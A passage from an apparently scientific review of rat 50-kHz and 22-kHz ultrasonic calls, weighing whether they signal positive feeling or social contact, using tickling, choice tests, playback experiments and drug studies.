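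For now, the inverted-U call is a promising sign of a good meal in male rats that eat in pairs. Its absence is much weaker evidence against a good meal, because 4 of the 21 pairs that got chocolate in the first two experiments never made the call.

### Trills and expected company

If each type of 50-kHz call simply marked a good state, rats should make the same types whether they expect food or play. Burke, Markovina and colleagues (2021), in *Rat 50 kHz Trill Calls*, tested this in young males. Six rats waited two minutes each day for a play partner, and six waited for pieces of chocolate. Two control groups waited for nothing. The rats in the play experiment lived alone during testing, and those in the food experiment were on restricted rations.

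By the seventh day, the rats expecting play called more than any other group, and the increase was mainly in trills and trills with jumps. The rats expecting chocolate called no more than their controls. On the first day, before any rat had learned what to expect, isolated rats trilled far more than hungry ones.

Trills therefore follow the wish for company at least as closely as a good state. Trill counts alone would suggest that young rats don't value chocolate, which is hard to believe. Adult rats do call when they expect food, so age may explain the missing calls, and the food-restricted rats may not have been very hungry. The isolated control rats also ran and jumped more than the food-restricted ones, which could have added to their calls. Trills are not exclusively social either, since they made up a large share of the few calls that the food groups gave by day seven. Comparisons of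 trills are safest between rats that have had the same company and expect the same kind of reward.

### Fights and separation

Rats also give 50-kHz calls in fights and when a resident first meets an intruder. Wöhr cites evidence that the dominant rat gives these calls, while the defeated one freezes and gives 22-kHz calls. If so, the 50-kHz calls may still reflect positive feeling, because winning a fight could well be rewarding.

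But in the early experiments in which researchers silenced one rat of a pair, the intruder under attack made nearly all the calls of both kinds. A rat under attack seems unlikely to be enjoying itself. Its high calls might instead help to calm the attacker, one of the functions that Burke and colleagues list for 50-kHz calls. The two results may differ because they come from different stages of a fight or different kinds of encounter. Until someone records each rat separately throughout the encounter, 50-kHz calls from a fighting pair are not evidence that either rat is in a good state.

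Separation is a clearer exception. Burke and colleagues note that rats give 50-kHz calls when someone takes a companion away, which a social animal is unlikely to enjoy. Champeil-Potokar and colleagues note that flat calls in particular do not always accompany pleasant events and may help rats coordinate with each other. A flat call from a rat that has just lost its cage mate is more plausibly an attempt to regain contact than a sign of pleasure.

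### Play between rats that cannot call

If the calls only expressed feeling, play should go on much as usual without them. Kisko (*The role of 50 kHz ultrasonic vocalizations as play signals in rats*, 2014) tested this by removing a 3-millimetre piece of the nerve to the larynx on each side in 16 young males. Another 16 had only a cut in the skin. None of the rats with cut nerves could then make ultrasonic calls.

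Kisko, Himmler and colleagues (2015) found that when neither rat in a pair could call, the two played less than control pairs and defended themselves differently. Bombail and colleagues add that silent rats swapped the roles of attacker and defender less than half as often, and these swaps help keep play from becoming one-sided. The calls therefore seem to help keep play going. However, the control operation did not touch the neck muscles, so soreness from the deeper surgery might explain some of the difference, even though the rats had painkillers and several days to recover.

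Two other results fit less well with the idea that the calls are invitations to play. In groups of two silent rats and two that could call, the rats showed no preference for playing with the callers. Kisko also counted calls in the 300 milliseconds before one rat touched another and in the 300 milliseconds after they separated. There were more calls before contact, as an invitation would require, but this was equally true when the approaching rat was silent, so the calls must have come from the rat about to be touched. That looks more like excitement about the coming contact than an announcement by the attacker.

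Adults depend on the calls more than juveniles do. Kisko found that when unfamiliar adult males met and one could not call, play was more likely to turn into aggression in some situations. She concluded that the calls mainly express affect in juveniles, while adult males also use them to manage risky encounters. Frequent calling between two young rats therefore probably means they are enjoying themselves, but between two adult strangers it may be an attempt to avoid a fight.

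### Contact signals or signs of affect?

Wöhr reviews the breeding and silencing experiments and studies of how rats respond to recorded calls, and argues that 50-kHz calls serve as social contact calls and play signals. This would explain why rats call to a partner behind a screen, why isolated rats trill so much, and why rats call after losing a companion. The simpler rule that high calls mean pleasure explains the first two reasonably well, but not the calls after losing a companion.

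The contact view explains calls during feeding less well. In the fasting study, the rats ate alone in their cages, with a cage mate behind a cardboard wall, and made most of their mealtime calls while feeding. In the chocolate study, the same two rats were together for both foods, so a need for company does not explain why they gave more inverted-U calls with chocolate. A supporter of the contact view could reply that the calls signal good food to other rats. Murata and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that rhesus monkeys have special calls for rare and highly preferred foods.

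The two views partly overlap. In *Who's laughing*, Burke, Pellis and Achterberg (2022) describe the calls in play as an expression of positive affect that may also work as a signal in some situations, and Wöhr himself calls them "socio-affective signals". A good mood may make a rat more inclined to seek contact, and its calls may then lead to contact. If so, the calls would depend on the rat's need for company and its chances of getting it, as well as on its affect.

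If 50-kHz calls mainly express affect, a rat with no companions should call less as its state gets worse. If they mainly serve to make contact, it should call more, at least while it expects an answer. The separation calls support the second prediction, so researchers should check whether rats have lost company before taking a rise in 50-kHz calls after a change of housing as a sign of better welfare.

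## Checking the calls against rats' choices and listeners' reactions

Rats make 50-kHz calls in many situations that could be pleasant, social or both, so listing those situations cannot show whether the calls express pleasure or serve a social purpose. A better check is to measure how much each rat values an experience, independently of its calls, and see whether the rats that called most also valued it most. Researchers have done this mainly with tickling. They have also played recorded calls to other rats to test how listeners react.

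### Whether rats want to be tickled

In *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats*, Burgdorf and Panksepp (2001) used three tests of whether tickling is rewarding. The rats worked for it, preferred a place where they had experienced it, and approached the hand that tickled them. The place preference is the most useful result, because the rat chooses when nobody is tickling it and its excitement has passed.

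In the same experiments, the rats that called more also approached the hand faster, and so did rats housed alone, which usually call more when tickled. *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward* (Panksepp and Burgdorf, 2000) also reports that rats housed alone learned tasks rewarded with tickling more quickly and avoided tickling less. When the experimenters swapped the housing, the rats' calling gradually shifted to match their new conditions. A fixed tendency to call can't explain this change within the same rats, but the change fits both the contact view and the pleasure view of the calls.

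Rats don't necessarily like tickling at first. In *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats*, adolescent rats avoided the hand and rarely called on the first day. They had begun to call by the fifth day and called more and more up to the tenth. A count of calls from a single early session may therefore reflect fear of the hand more than how much the rat will come to like being tickled.

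Approach is also a rather noisy measure. Hammond (2022), in *Methods of inducing and assessing positive experiences in juvenile male Wistar rats*, compared ordinary handling with a playful kind that mixes chasing, tickling and a few short pins. Rats handled playfully one at a time called more and approached the experimenter more than the controls did, but during the pauses in handling, the individuals that called more were not the ones that approached more. When Hammond handled rats in pairs, those that called more did tend to approach more.

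### The affective bias test

The affective bias test measures how good an experience was by its effect on a memory. If a rat finds food while it is in a good state, it later prefers the material in which it found the food. *Further validation of the affective bias test* (2017) describes the procedure, which takes five days once the rat has learned to dig for food:

1. On each of the first four days, the rat chooses between two bowls filled with different digging materials. One hides a food pellet. The other has a crushed pellet mixed in, so that the rat cannot find the food by smell.
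2. On two of those days, the rat has the treatment, such as tickling, and finds its pellets in material A. On the other two days, it has the control procedure and finds the same kind of pellet in material B.
3. On the fifth day, the experimenter offers A and B together for the first time. Both have yielded equally good food, so a rat with no bias should choose them equally often.

The experimenters vary which material goes with the treatment, so a natural liking for one material cancels out across rats. They also check that each rat can do the task before testing starts. In the version described in *Differences in how NMDA antagonists modulate negative affective biases in male rats*, a rat must make six correct choices in a row within 20 trials.

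This design controls for arousal better than most. The rat makes its final choice between two bowls without any tickling, so a rat that is only excited has no reason to favour either. Arousal on the earlier days might still have strengthened the memory of the food. But if arousal alone made the food seem better, stressful treatments should do the same, and instead negative states make rats less likely to choose the material they dug in at the time.

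Hinchcliffe and colleagues used the test on 16 male Lister Hooded rats. They tickled each rat for 30 seconds before two of its four training sessions and counted its 50-kHz calls. On average, the rats preferred the material paired with tickling (p = 0.0003). The strength of this preference varied a lot between rats, and those that called more tended to show a stronger preference (correlation 0.89, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one).

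Sixteen rats is a small sample, so it is worth working out how uncertain that figure is. Correlations cannot exceed 1, which makes their errors lopsided. The usual remedy is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which the errors are roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.89 / 0.11) ≈ 1.42

On this scale the standard error depends only on the number of rats, and is 1/√(16 − 3), or about 0.28. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.42, from about 0.88 to 1.97, which converts back to correlations of about 0.71 to 0.96. Even at the lowest correlation, calling would account for about half of the variation in preference (0.71² ≈ 0.5), a close link for a behavioural measure.

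A week later, the researchers timed each rat's approach to the experimenter's hand. Quicker rats tended to have called more (r = −0.42) and to have shown a stronger preference (r = −0.47), but neither correlation was significant. Hinchcliffe and colleagues suggest that approach may be an insensitive measure of positive affect. The same calculation gives an interval of about −0.78 to 0.04 for the second correlation, so a fairly strong relation is still possible. The results are therefore compatible with the link between calling and approach that Burgdorf and Panksepp found.

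The larger limitation is that the experiment used only one strain, one sex and one context. Male and female rats do not always call alike. Rats that expect chocolate also call more before it arrives than while they eat it, so a scale worked out during tickling may not apply to meals. Hinchcliffe and colleagues recommend using the affective bias test on calls during play, mating and fighting, and on 22-kHz calls, to see whether those are graded too. Their later paper, *The use of ball pits and playpens*, uses calls as a sign of positive affect in male rats of the same strain. That is a sensible use of the finding, but the evidence that call rate measures the strength of the feeling still comes from tickling.

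The correlation is also across different rats, so it shows that rats that called more than others liked tickling more. It does not show that an individual rat felt better on days when it called more, which people checking a rat's welfare often need to know.

### The judgement bias test

Anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worse outcome when a situation is unclear. Experimenters use the judgement bias test to look for the same tendency in animals. They teach an animal that one signal means something good and another means something bad, then present a signal in between. An animal that responds as if the good outcome were coming is presumably in a better emotional state.

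Rygula, Pluta and Popik (2012), in *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic*, trained 26 male rats with two tones, one at 2,000 Hz and one at 9,000 Hz. After one tone, pressing the left lever brought sugar water. After the other, pressing the right lever prevented a foot shock. The tone paired with each lever varied between rats. In the test, the rats also heard ten tones at 5,000 Hz, after which neither lever had any effect. The researchers took the share of these ten tones after which a rat pressed the sugar lever and subtracted the share after which it pressed the shock-avoidance lever. A rat that pressed the sugar lever seven times and the shock-avoidance lever three times would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

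Each rat took the test twice, on consecutive days. Just before one test, the experimenter held the rat on its back and tickled it for 30 seconds. Before the other, the experimenter held it the same way without tickling.

Tickling made no significant difference overall. The researchers then split the rats into two groups of 13 by how many calls they had made during tickling. The high callers each made more than 21 calls and averaged 60, while the low callers averaged 5. After tickling, the high callers were more optimistic than they had been after being held (p = 0.010) and more optimistic than the low callers (p = 0.019). They responded to the two trained tones as before, so tickling had not simply made them press the sugar lever more. The comparison with being held used the same rats on two days, so a naturally optimistic temperament in vocal rats cannot fully explain that difference.

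The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared only after the rats were split at the median number of calls, so it needs to be replicated, and the split puts a rat that made 22 calls in the same group as one that made 134. Lying on its back in someone's hand for half a minute is also not much like play for a rat, which may be why half the rats hardly called.

Rygula and colleagues treated the calls as a direct measure of positive emotion and used them to support the judgement bias test. Learning what the calls mean requires the reverse, using the test to interpret the calls, and the conclusion is then only as good as the separate evidence for the test. That evidence is decent. Bierbaum, Mainzer and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing consistency and flexibility*, cite experiments in which bright light made rats more pessimistic, and others in which drugs or better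 housing changed animals' judgements. They also cite failures, such as a study in which pigs in barren and enriched pens differed in stress hormones but not in judgements.

The two choice tests nonetheless gave similar results. One relies on memory of a past reward and the other on expectations about an unclear signal, and different laboratories ran them on different strains. In both, the rats that called showed signs of a good state after tickling, while the rats that called little showed hardly any. A rat that stays quiet during tickling is probably not enjoying itself, so the handler should stop.

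### Sweet water and quiet rats

Many laboratories use sucrose preference to judge whether a rat has lost its capacity for pleasure. They give the rat a bottle of weak sugar solution and a bottle of water, and measure how much it drinks from each. If the 50-kHz call rate reflected a general capacity for pleasure, rats that call less should also show a weaker preference for the sugar solution.

Sundarakrishnan and Clarke (2022), in *Stable long-term individual differences in 50-kHz vocalization rate and call subtype prevalence*, tested whether sucrose preference was related to calling in 24 adult male rats. For 24 days they alternated one-hour sucrose tests with 20-minute recordings of each rat alone in a plain box. Sucrose preference was not significantly related to the call rate or to the share of trills or flat calls. Some earlier studies had found that rats with a stronger preference called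 more, while others had found no link.

With 24 rats and the strict 1% threshold that Sundarakrishnan and Clarke chose, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to count as significant, so they could easily have missed a modest one. Sucrose preference is also a doubtful measure of feeling, because depressed people do not reliably lose their liking for sweet things. Hammond did find that playful handling of single rats raised both their calling and their intake of a much sweeter solution, but that was a response to a good experience, whereas Sundarakrishnan and Clarke recorded rats when little was happening to them. Their finding is a reason not to treat a rat's everyday call rate as a measure of its general happiness, but it is little evidence against the view that calls during tickling reflect positive feeling.

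In the same recordings, some rats gave hundreds of 50-kHz calls in a session, while five of the 24 gave fewer than five calls in at least one pair of sessions. Differences in both the number and type of calls lasted through the 24 days and were still there three months later. Most rats favoured either trills or flat calls, and the rats with the largest share of trills had the smallest share of flat calls. Someone who scored trills as positive and flat calls as neutral would have rated some rats happier than others for months, even though the box and routine were the same.

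Rats also show stable differences in how much they call when tickled. In *Odour conditioning of positive affective states*, rats that called more in their first tickling session tended to call more in their fifth (r = 0.53).

A rat's calls are best compared with its own baseline. Suppose rat A usually gives 200 calls in a session and rat B gives 10. After a change of cage, A gives 100 and B gives 20. A's calling has halved and B's has doubled, but the average has fallen from 105 to 60 because A calls far more than B. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the new cage was worse for both rats. Using each rat's ratio to its own baseline keeps the noisiest rat from dominating the result.

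Calling rises steeply over the first few tickling sessions. By the fifth, the rats in *Odour conditioning of positive affective states* also called more on days without tickling, apparently because they had come to associate the place with tickling. A baseline from the first day would therefore make almost any later treatment look beneficial. It is better to wait until calling levels off before measuring the baseline, or to give control rats the same number of sessions.

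These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.89. When every rat gets the same 30 seconds of tickling, differences in calling seem to follow differences in how much the rats like it. In a quiet box, the rats have no shared pleasure to respond to, and their calls may mostly reflect temperament or a wish for company.

### What rats do when they hear the calls

Playback experiments test how rats respond to calls without a caller present. In 2007, Wöhr and Schwarting tested 12 juvenile males one at a time on a raised eight-arm maze, with a loudspeaker beyond the end of one arm. Before the playback, the rats preferred the arms farthest from the loudspeaker. During a minute of 50-kHz calls, they moved about more, and they entered the three arms nearest the loudspeaker more often and stayed there longer. The 22-kHz calls had no such effect, and the rats moved less during them than during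 the 50-kHz calls.

In two further experiments, the researchers replaced each call with a plain tone of the same length, pitch and timing. The tones also attracted rats, and adults in particular did not clearly distinguish them from real calls. So the rats were responding at least partly to a rhythm of short, high sounds, and the jumps and sweeps in pitch that researchers link to positive feeling were not needed to attract them.

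Rats might approach the calls only out of curiosity, so it matters whether they will work to hear them. Wöhr and Schwarting cite an experiment by Burgdorf and colleagues in which rats learned an action that turned on playback of 50-kHz calls. The calls were therefore a reward by Paul and Mendl's definition. Wöhr and Schwarting also cite Endres and colleagues, who played 50-kHz calls to rats and saw no change in their behaviour.

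The calls also affect listeners' heart rates. In *Playback of Alarm and Appetitive Calls*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues (2020) played ten-second recordings to 61 rats in a cage like their home cage. Heart rate rose after 50-kHz calls and fell during and after 22-kHz calls. In the rats whose heartbeats the researchers examined one by one, the fall took about two to five seconds. Artificial tones had similar but weaker effects. The rats also moved faster during the 50-kHz calls and slower after the 22-kHz calls, and movement raises heart rate regardless of mood. These changes show that listeners react differently to the two calls, but heart rate is mainly a measure of arousal and a poor measure of valence.

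#### Calling back

Rats often answer 50-kHz playback with calls of their own. This could mean that the caller's good state has spread to them, but listeners don't seem to simply match the caller's state. In the experiment by Olszyński and colleagues, rats housed in pairs gave an average of 60 calls in the two minutes after 50-kHz playback began, and about 20 after 22-kHz playback. Nearly all the calls in both cases were 50-kHz calls, whereas matching should have produced 22-kHz alarm calls in response to the 22-kHz playback.

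Hammond played recordings of 50-kHz calls to four separate groups of rats, and each group called more than it did during background noise. White noise had the same effect when the rats first heard it, but the effect had gone by the fifth day. Some of the first response to any playback is therefore probably a reaction to novelty. But after five days of hearing 50-kHz calls, rats also played more, which is harder to explain by novelty.

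The calls rats make in answer to 50-kHz calls complicate matters further. In *Response Calls Evoked by Playback of Natural 50-kHz Ultrasonic Vocalizations in Rats*, Berz, Wöhr and Schwarting (2022) recorded juvenile males on a maze or platform. In one group, the rats were silent for the five minutes before playback, then 23 of 24 answered, averaging about 124 calls each. But most of the answers were at around 30 kHz and lasted about 0.3 seconds, closer to alarm calls than to the calls the rats were hearing. Many rats began near 50 kHz and soon dropped to the lower pitch.

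Berz and colleagues suggest that the low-frequency replies might be attempts to contact or appease the unseen rat, or might express frustration. Frustration is plausible because the listening rat runs to the sound and finds only a loudspeaker.

### Startle and judgement during playback

Curiosity is a less plausible explanation for a reflex than for rats approaching a sound. In *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, published in November 2026, Bartsoen and colleagues measured how strongly rats flinched at loud bursts of noise while recorded calls played. They tested 24 rats, half of them female, as juveniles and again as young adults, then repeated the experiment with 32 new rats.

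The 50-kHz calls reduced the startle response in both sexes, at both ages and in both cohorts. The 22-kHz calls did not increase it. The researchers suspected that background noise on the recording had made the alarm calls less convincing, so they removed it for the second cohort, but the result was the same.

Bartsoen and colleagues conclude that the 50-kHz calls put listeners in a positive state. They acknowledge that the calls might only have made the listeners less anxious, since drugs that reduce anxiety also reduce startle. But they point out that the listeners answered with 50-kHz calls, and that startle fell most in the rats that answered most. That comparison included 18 high callers and only six low callers, and it treats calls as evidence of affect, which is the claim in question.

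Another possible explanation is that a faint sound just before a loud one weakens the startle reflex, whatever the sound means to the animal. Short, frequent 50-kHz calls would often fall just before a burst. Neither experiment included plain tones with the same rhythm, which would be an easy and valuable control.

Bierbaum and colleagues tested whether playback changes judgement. They trained female rats that one side arm of a maze held a piece of sweet cereal and the other a piece soaked in bitter quinine, then timed how fast they ran down a middle arm. To allow for slow runners, they calculated

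(middle − sweet) / (bitter − sweet)

from the three running times. A rat that took 4 seconds to reach the sweet cereal, 20 to reach the bitter and 8 to reach the end of the middle arm would score 4/16, or 0.25, which is fairly optimistic.

Bierbaum and colleagues played 50-kHz calls to 11 rats and 22-kHz calls to another 11 for ten minutes before the test. The groups did not differ in their judgements or in three standard tests of anxiety. Saito and colleagues had earlier found that 50-kHz calls made rats more optimistic and 22-kHz calls made them more pessimistic. Bierbaum's team used recordings from Saito's group, but Saito's rats were males of another strain and listened for 20 minutes. The newer study also had no silent control, so if both recordings shifted the rats in the same direction, it could not have shown this. With so few rats, it is better evidence that the effect is fragile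 than that it does not exist.

### Telling the calls apart

Training is another way to find out what the calls mean to a listener. In *Operant Discrimination Of Emotional Calls In Rats*, Hakataya, Saito and colleagues (2026) suggest that the calls' links with good and bad states may affect how readily rats learn to tell them apart. If a rat easily learned that a 50-kHz call signals food but struggled to learn the same about a 22-kHz call, that would show the calls already had some value for it. Learning to tell the calls apart would show much less, because they differ so much in pitch and length that a rat could do it without any emotional response.

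People can also sort the calls into positive and negative when the pitch is lowered. In *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, Maier and colleagues played lowered calls to ten people, who chose between fear, sadness, joy and satisfaction. All ten gave the 22-kHz calls a negative label and the 50-kHz calls a positive one. A second group of 19 heard new recordings at three different pitches. All 19 were correct at the middle pitch, and the estimated chance of a correct answer across all three was 89%. They did not consistently hear the calls as high or low in arousal.

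Guessing does not explain this result, but each group heard only one recording of each kind, and adding listeners cannot make up for that. The second group also heard the pitches in a fixed order and could compare the sounds before answering. More importantly, an answer counted as correct if it matched what researchers already believe about the calls. The result suggests that people hear long, falling sounds as unhappy and quick chirps as cheerful, but it is not independent evidence about how the rats felt.

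### From the listener back to the caller

Plain tones attract rats even though no animal made them, so a call that attracts a rat need not come from a happy caller. The 50-kHz calls that Wöhr and Schwarting played came from a male exploring a cage that smelled of a cage mate. He may have been enjoying himself or looking for his companion, and the listeners would have approached in either case.

A call can benefit the caller by putting the listener in a state the caller does not share. If a rat under attack gives high calls that calm its attacker, the attacker relaxes while the caller is still afraid. Bartsoen and colleagues cite evidence that rats startle more while they are giving 22-kHz alarm calls, yet hearing the calls did not make other rats startle more. Judged by listeners' reactions, the alarm call would seem neutral, although the caller is probably in a bad state.

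Listeners' reactions give some indirect information about the caller's feelings. Rats approach 50-kHz calls, which they would have little reason to do if the calls usually came from dangerous places. This suggests that the calls have tended to accompany something worth approaching, which could be play, food or company. If listeners are approaching for company, their approach doesn't show that the caller is contented, because a lonely rat also offers company.

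A more direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could record rats during tickling, use the affective bias test to measure how much each one liked it, and then play the recordings to listeners that had never met those rats. The recordings would be matched for number of calls and loudness. If listeners still preferred the calls of the rats that had enjoyed the tickling most, the calls would have to contain information about the caller's state that can't be obtained by counting them.

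## Testing the calls with drugs

A drug can change a rat's state while its cage, companions and handling stay the same. If the calls reflect whether a rat feels good or bad, drugs that rats seek should increase 50-kHz calls, drugs that they avoid should reduce them, and drugs that relieve anxiety should reduce 22-kHz calls. Amphetamine and cocaine fit the first prediction, but morphine, nicotine and MDMA (ecstasy) often do not, although all three are rewarding. Anti-anxiety drugs mostly reduce 22-kHz calls, but some do so only at close to the doses that make rats drowsy.

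A drug can also affect calling without changing how the rat feels, by making it run, slowing its breathing or sedating it. A stimulant raises arousal and activity whether it makes the rat feel better or worse, so an increase in calls after a stimulant is weak evidence of positive feeling by itself. The most informative experiments measure calling, movement and the rat's later choices separately.

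### Amphetamine and cocaine

Amphetamine is the most potent drug trigger of 50-kHz calls, according to *Inter-individual differences in serotonin and glutamate co-transmission*. Its effect depends heavily on the nucleus accumbens. *Neurobiology of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats* (Burgdorf, Wood and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier experiments in which amphetamine injected into this region raised the call rate about 35-fold. Brudzynski reports that calling rises with the dose of dopamine-like drugs injected there, and that raclopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, counteracts the effect. Rats also learn to give themselves amphetamine injections into the accumbens, so the injections are rewarding.

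Lawson, Flores and colleagues (2021), in *Nucleus Accumbens Chemogenetic Inhibition Suppresses Amphetamine-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, made neurons in rats' nucleus accumbens sensitive to a drug that would silence them. Silencing these neurons reduced the calls that the rats made after an ordinary injection of amphetamine. Brudzynski and Burgdorf (2021), in *Recent Studies of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, note that the number of trills fell while the number of flat calls did not change.

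*Differential effects of amphetamine on ultrasonic vocalizations and locomotor activity* (Banjac, Elersič and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 male Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain used as a model of depression, with 36 ordinary Wistar males. Amphetamine raised calling in both strains, but the Wistar-Kyoto rats called less than the others after every injection, including salt water. This may be because they enjoy things less, or just because the strain is quiet.

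None of this shows whether the calls reflect reward or excitement, because amphetamine also makes rats more active. In *Adult rat ultrasonic vocalizations and reward*, Erden, Sundarakrishnan and Clarke (2024) tested whether the rats that called most on cocaine also valued it most. In two place preference experiments, one with 24 male rats and one with 20, cocaine increased calling and movement, and the rats came to prefer the floor texture they associated with it. But the strength of a rat's preference was unrelated to how much it had called, and the rats that cocaine excited most were not the ones whose calling increased most.

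These results count against a simple link between the calls and either reward or movement. But with so few rats, as in the sucrose preference experiment, a modest link could easily be missed. The way the rats received the drug may also matter. Erden and colleagues injected cocaine into the abdomen, and they cite evidence that the resulting place preference does not depend on dopamine, whereas the preference from cocaine injected into a vein does. If the calls depend on dopamine and this preference does not, there is little reason to expect the two to match.

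The same experiments include a drug effect that may have appeared by chance. Propranolol, a beta-blocker that people don't take for pleasure, increased calling when given alone in the first place-preference experiment, without changing movement (p = 0.0005), but it had no significant effect on calling in three other comparisons. The increase came from comparing two separate groups of 12, so a few rats that naturally call a lot could have produced it. Two of the other three comparisons tested each rat both with and without the drug, which avoids this problem.

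### An opioid that made only some rats call

The closest match between calls and choices comes from DAMGO, a synthetic opioid that acts on mu receptors, the main target of morphine. Burgdorf and colleagues injected it into the ventral tegmental area, where the mesolimbic dopamine system begins. Each rat spent half an hour in a white compartment after DAMGO and half an hour in a black one after salt water. The researchers measured each rat's place preference before and after this training.

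The researchers classed a rat as a caller if DAMGO at least doubled its 50-kHz calls in the first five minutes, or if it called more after DAMGO than after salt water in both the first and the second five minutes. The callers spent more time in the white compartment after training than before (p < 0.05). The other rats showed no preference. The published tests imply that there were 6 callers and 11 non-callers, one rat fewer than the 18 in the methods section.

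The rats chose without the drug, so the excitement it caused can't directly explain their preference. But a significant result in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differ. If the changes in preference varied about equally in both groups, the published figures give a p value of roughly 0.04 for the difference between the groups, which is fairly weak evidence from so few rats.

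The injection may also have worked better in some rats because the needle landed closer to the right cells. Calling and preference would then rise together even if the calls expressed only excitement. The experiment shows that the two can rise together when an opioid acts on this region, but not that calls measure how much a rat liked the drug.

### Morphine, nicotine and MDMA

Morphine acts on the same receptors as DAMGO, and rats readily come to prefer places where they have had it. Wright, Deng and Clarke (2012, *Failure of rewarding and locomotor stimulant doses of morphine*) tested morphine on 64 male rats at doses low enough not to immobilise them.

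In one test, 24 rats received salt water, morphine at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, and morphine at 3 milligrams per kilogram, each on a different day. Both morphine doses made them move more and call less, and the higher dose almost stopped their calls. In a later experiment, 16 rats received the lower dose on one floor texture and salt water on another. Morphine reduced their calling in the first two drug sessions, but they later strongly preferred the texture paired with morphine. Amphetamine later raised their call rates, so they were able to call.

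If calls track either positive feeling or movement, morphine should have increased them, but they fell. Sedation is a poor explanation because the rats were more active than usual. Wright and colleagues suggest that the calls may be unrelated to reward, that they may reflect a different part of reward from place preference, or that other effects of morphine may have masked the link. For example, morphine acts on receptors outside the brain in a way that rats find aversive, and it can quiet neurons that release noradrenaline, which rats need to make 50-kHz calls. Opioids can also slow breathing, and the experiments did not record sniffing. Injecting DAMGO into one small part of the brain avoids most of these side effects, which may be why it made some rats call more.

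The suppression wore off when rats received morphine repeatedly in the same place. Banjac and colleagues report that, across studies, calling falls or stays the same after a first dose and rises after repeated doses in some experiments but not in others.

Some other rewarding drugs also fail to raise calling. Simola, Fenu and colleagues (2012), in *Pharmacological characterization of 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, gave each male rat a single dose of one drug. Amphetamine and methylphenidate, another stimulant, raised the number of 50-kHz calls, while MDMA, morphine and nicotine did not at any dose tested. Simola, Frau and colleagues (2014), in *Direct and long-lasting effects elicited by repeated drug administration*, gave rats five doses and later put them back in the cage where they had received the drug.

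| Drug | 50-kHz calls after a single dose | Calls on returning to the drug cage |
|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | More | Yes |
| Methylphenidate | More | Not tested |
| MDMA | No increase | Yes |
| Morphine | No increase | Yes, the most |
| Nicotine | No increase | Yes, the fewest |

The drugs that did not increase the number of calls still changed the calls' pitch and the mix of call types. Simola reviewed drug studies in *Rat ultrasonic vocalizations and behavioral neuropharmacology* and found no convincing evidence that these changes reflect how rewarding a drug is.

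The review suggests that dopamine explains the difference, because amphetamine and similar stimulants release far more of it in the shell, or outer part, of the accumbens than other rewarding drugs do. *Neurophysiological and Neurochemical Effects of the Putative Cognitive Enhancer (S)-CE-123* supports this. That compound and a form of modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, act on the dopamine system, but they released little dopamine in the shell and did not change rats' calling. If this explanation is right, a high call count after a drug mainly shows that the drug released a lot of dopamine in the shell, and a drug could make a rat feel good in some other way without making it call.

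### Places paired with drugs

Recording a rat in a place where it previously had a drug avoids the drug's immediate effects on movement and breathing. In two early studies, from 1999 and 2001, Panksepp's group found that rats called more in places or near cues they associated with morphine. Simola and colleagues got a similar result with the rats they put back in the drug cage.

Wright and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their rats clearly preferred the morphine texture but called no more on it than on the other texture, whether they could choose between the two or were confined to one. Most of the early studies used different procedures, and one used a higher morphine dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram. The early studies also counted calls with a bat detector, which Wright and colleagues consider less reliable than spectrograms. The number of calls in a drug-paired place may therefore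 depend on the dose and on how strongly the place reminds the rat of the drug.

The evidence is weaker for drugs that rats avoid. Burgdorf and colleagues state that aversive drugs reduce 50-kHz calls, but they cite the same two early studies, so the doubts about counting apply here too. However, Wright and colleagues list reports of 50-kHz calls from rats in morphine withdrawal and rats breathing carbon dioxide, and neither experience is likely to be pleasant.

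The type of call may explain some of these exceptions. Erden and colleagues report that flat calls made up a larger share of 50-kHz calls during morphine withdrawal and after drugs that block opioid receptors or D1 dopamine receptors. They propose that flat calls reflect negative states and trills positive ones. Their own cocaine results support this only weakly, because cocaine significantly lowered the share of flat calls in only some tests and its effect on trills was not significant at their 1% threshold in any test. *Alternating self-administration sessions of cocaine and heroin impact drug-related motivation and vocalisations* instead describes trills as a sign of maximum arousal, which would explain why they increase after a stimulant without assuming that the rats feel pleasure.

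### Blocking dopamine

If dopamine drives the calls, blocking its receptors should reduce them. Burgdorf and colleagues gave adult female rats flupenthixol, which blocks D1 and D2 dopamine receptors, and tickled them for two minutes. All the rats had previously made more than 50 high-frequency calls per session. The drug reduced frequency-modulated 50-kHz calls but did not significantly change flat calls or 22-kHz calls. It also reduced frequency-modulated calls in eight other rats during electrical brain stimulation.

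Flupenthixol made the tickled rats much less active, however. The published tests allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Dividing a paired t value by the square root of the number of rats gives the average change as a multiple of the spread in individual changes:

movement: 6.47 / √18 ≈ 1.5

frequency-modulated calls: 2.34 / √18 ≈ 0.55

Flupenthixol slowed the rats far more consistently than it reduced their calls, so slower movement could account for much of the fall in calls. Burgdorf and colleagues reply that damage to the ventral tegmental area also reduced these calls but did not slow the rats. This reasonably supports a role for dopamine in calling, but it does not show how much of flupenthixol's effect came from a change in feeling.

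Calls in anticipation of a reward also depend on these systems. In 2014 Buck and colleagues reported that blocking either D1 dopamine receptors or mu-opioid receptors suppressed the 50-kHz calls that rats give when they expect tasty food. This fits with Murata and colleagues' finding that naloxone reduced rats' calls before the chocolate arrived.

Dopamine does not seem to drive every call a rat makes in a social setting. Berz and colleagues found that rats still answered recorded 50-kHz calls when a drug blocked dopamine transmission. But most of the answers were around 30 kHz, so they are not clear evidence against dopamine's role in ordinary 50-kHz calls.

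### Anxiety drugs and 22-kHz calls

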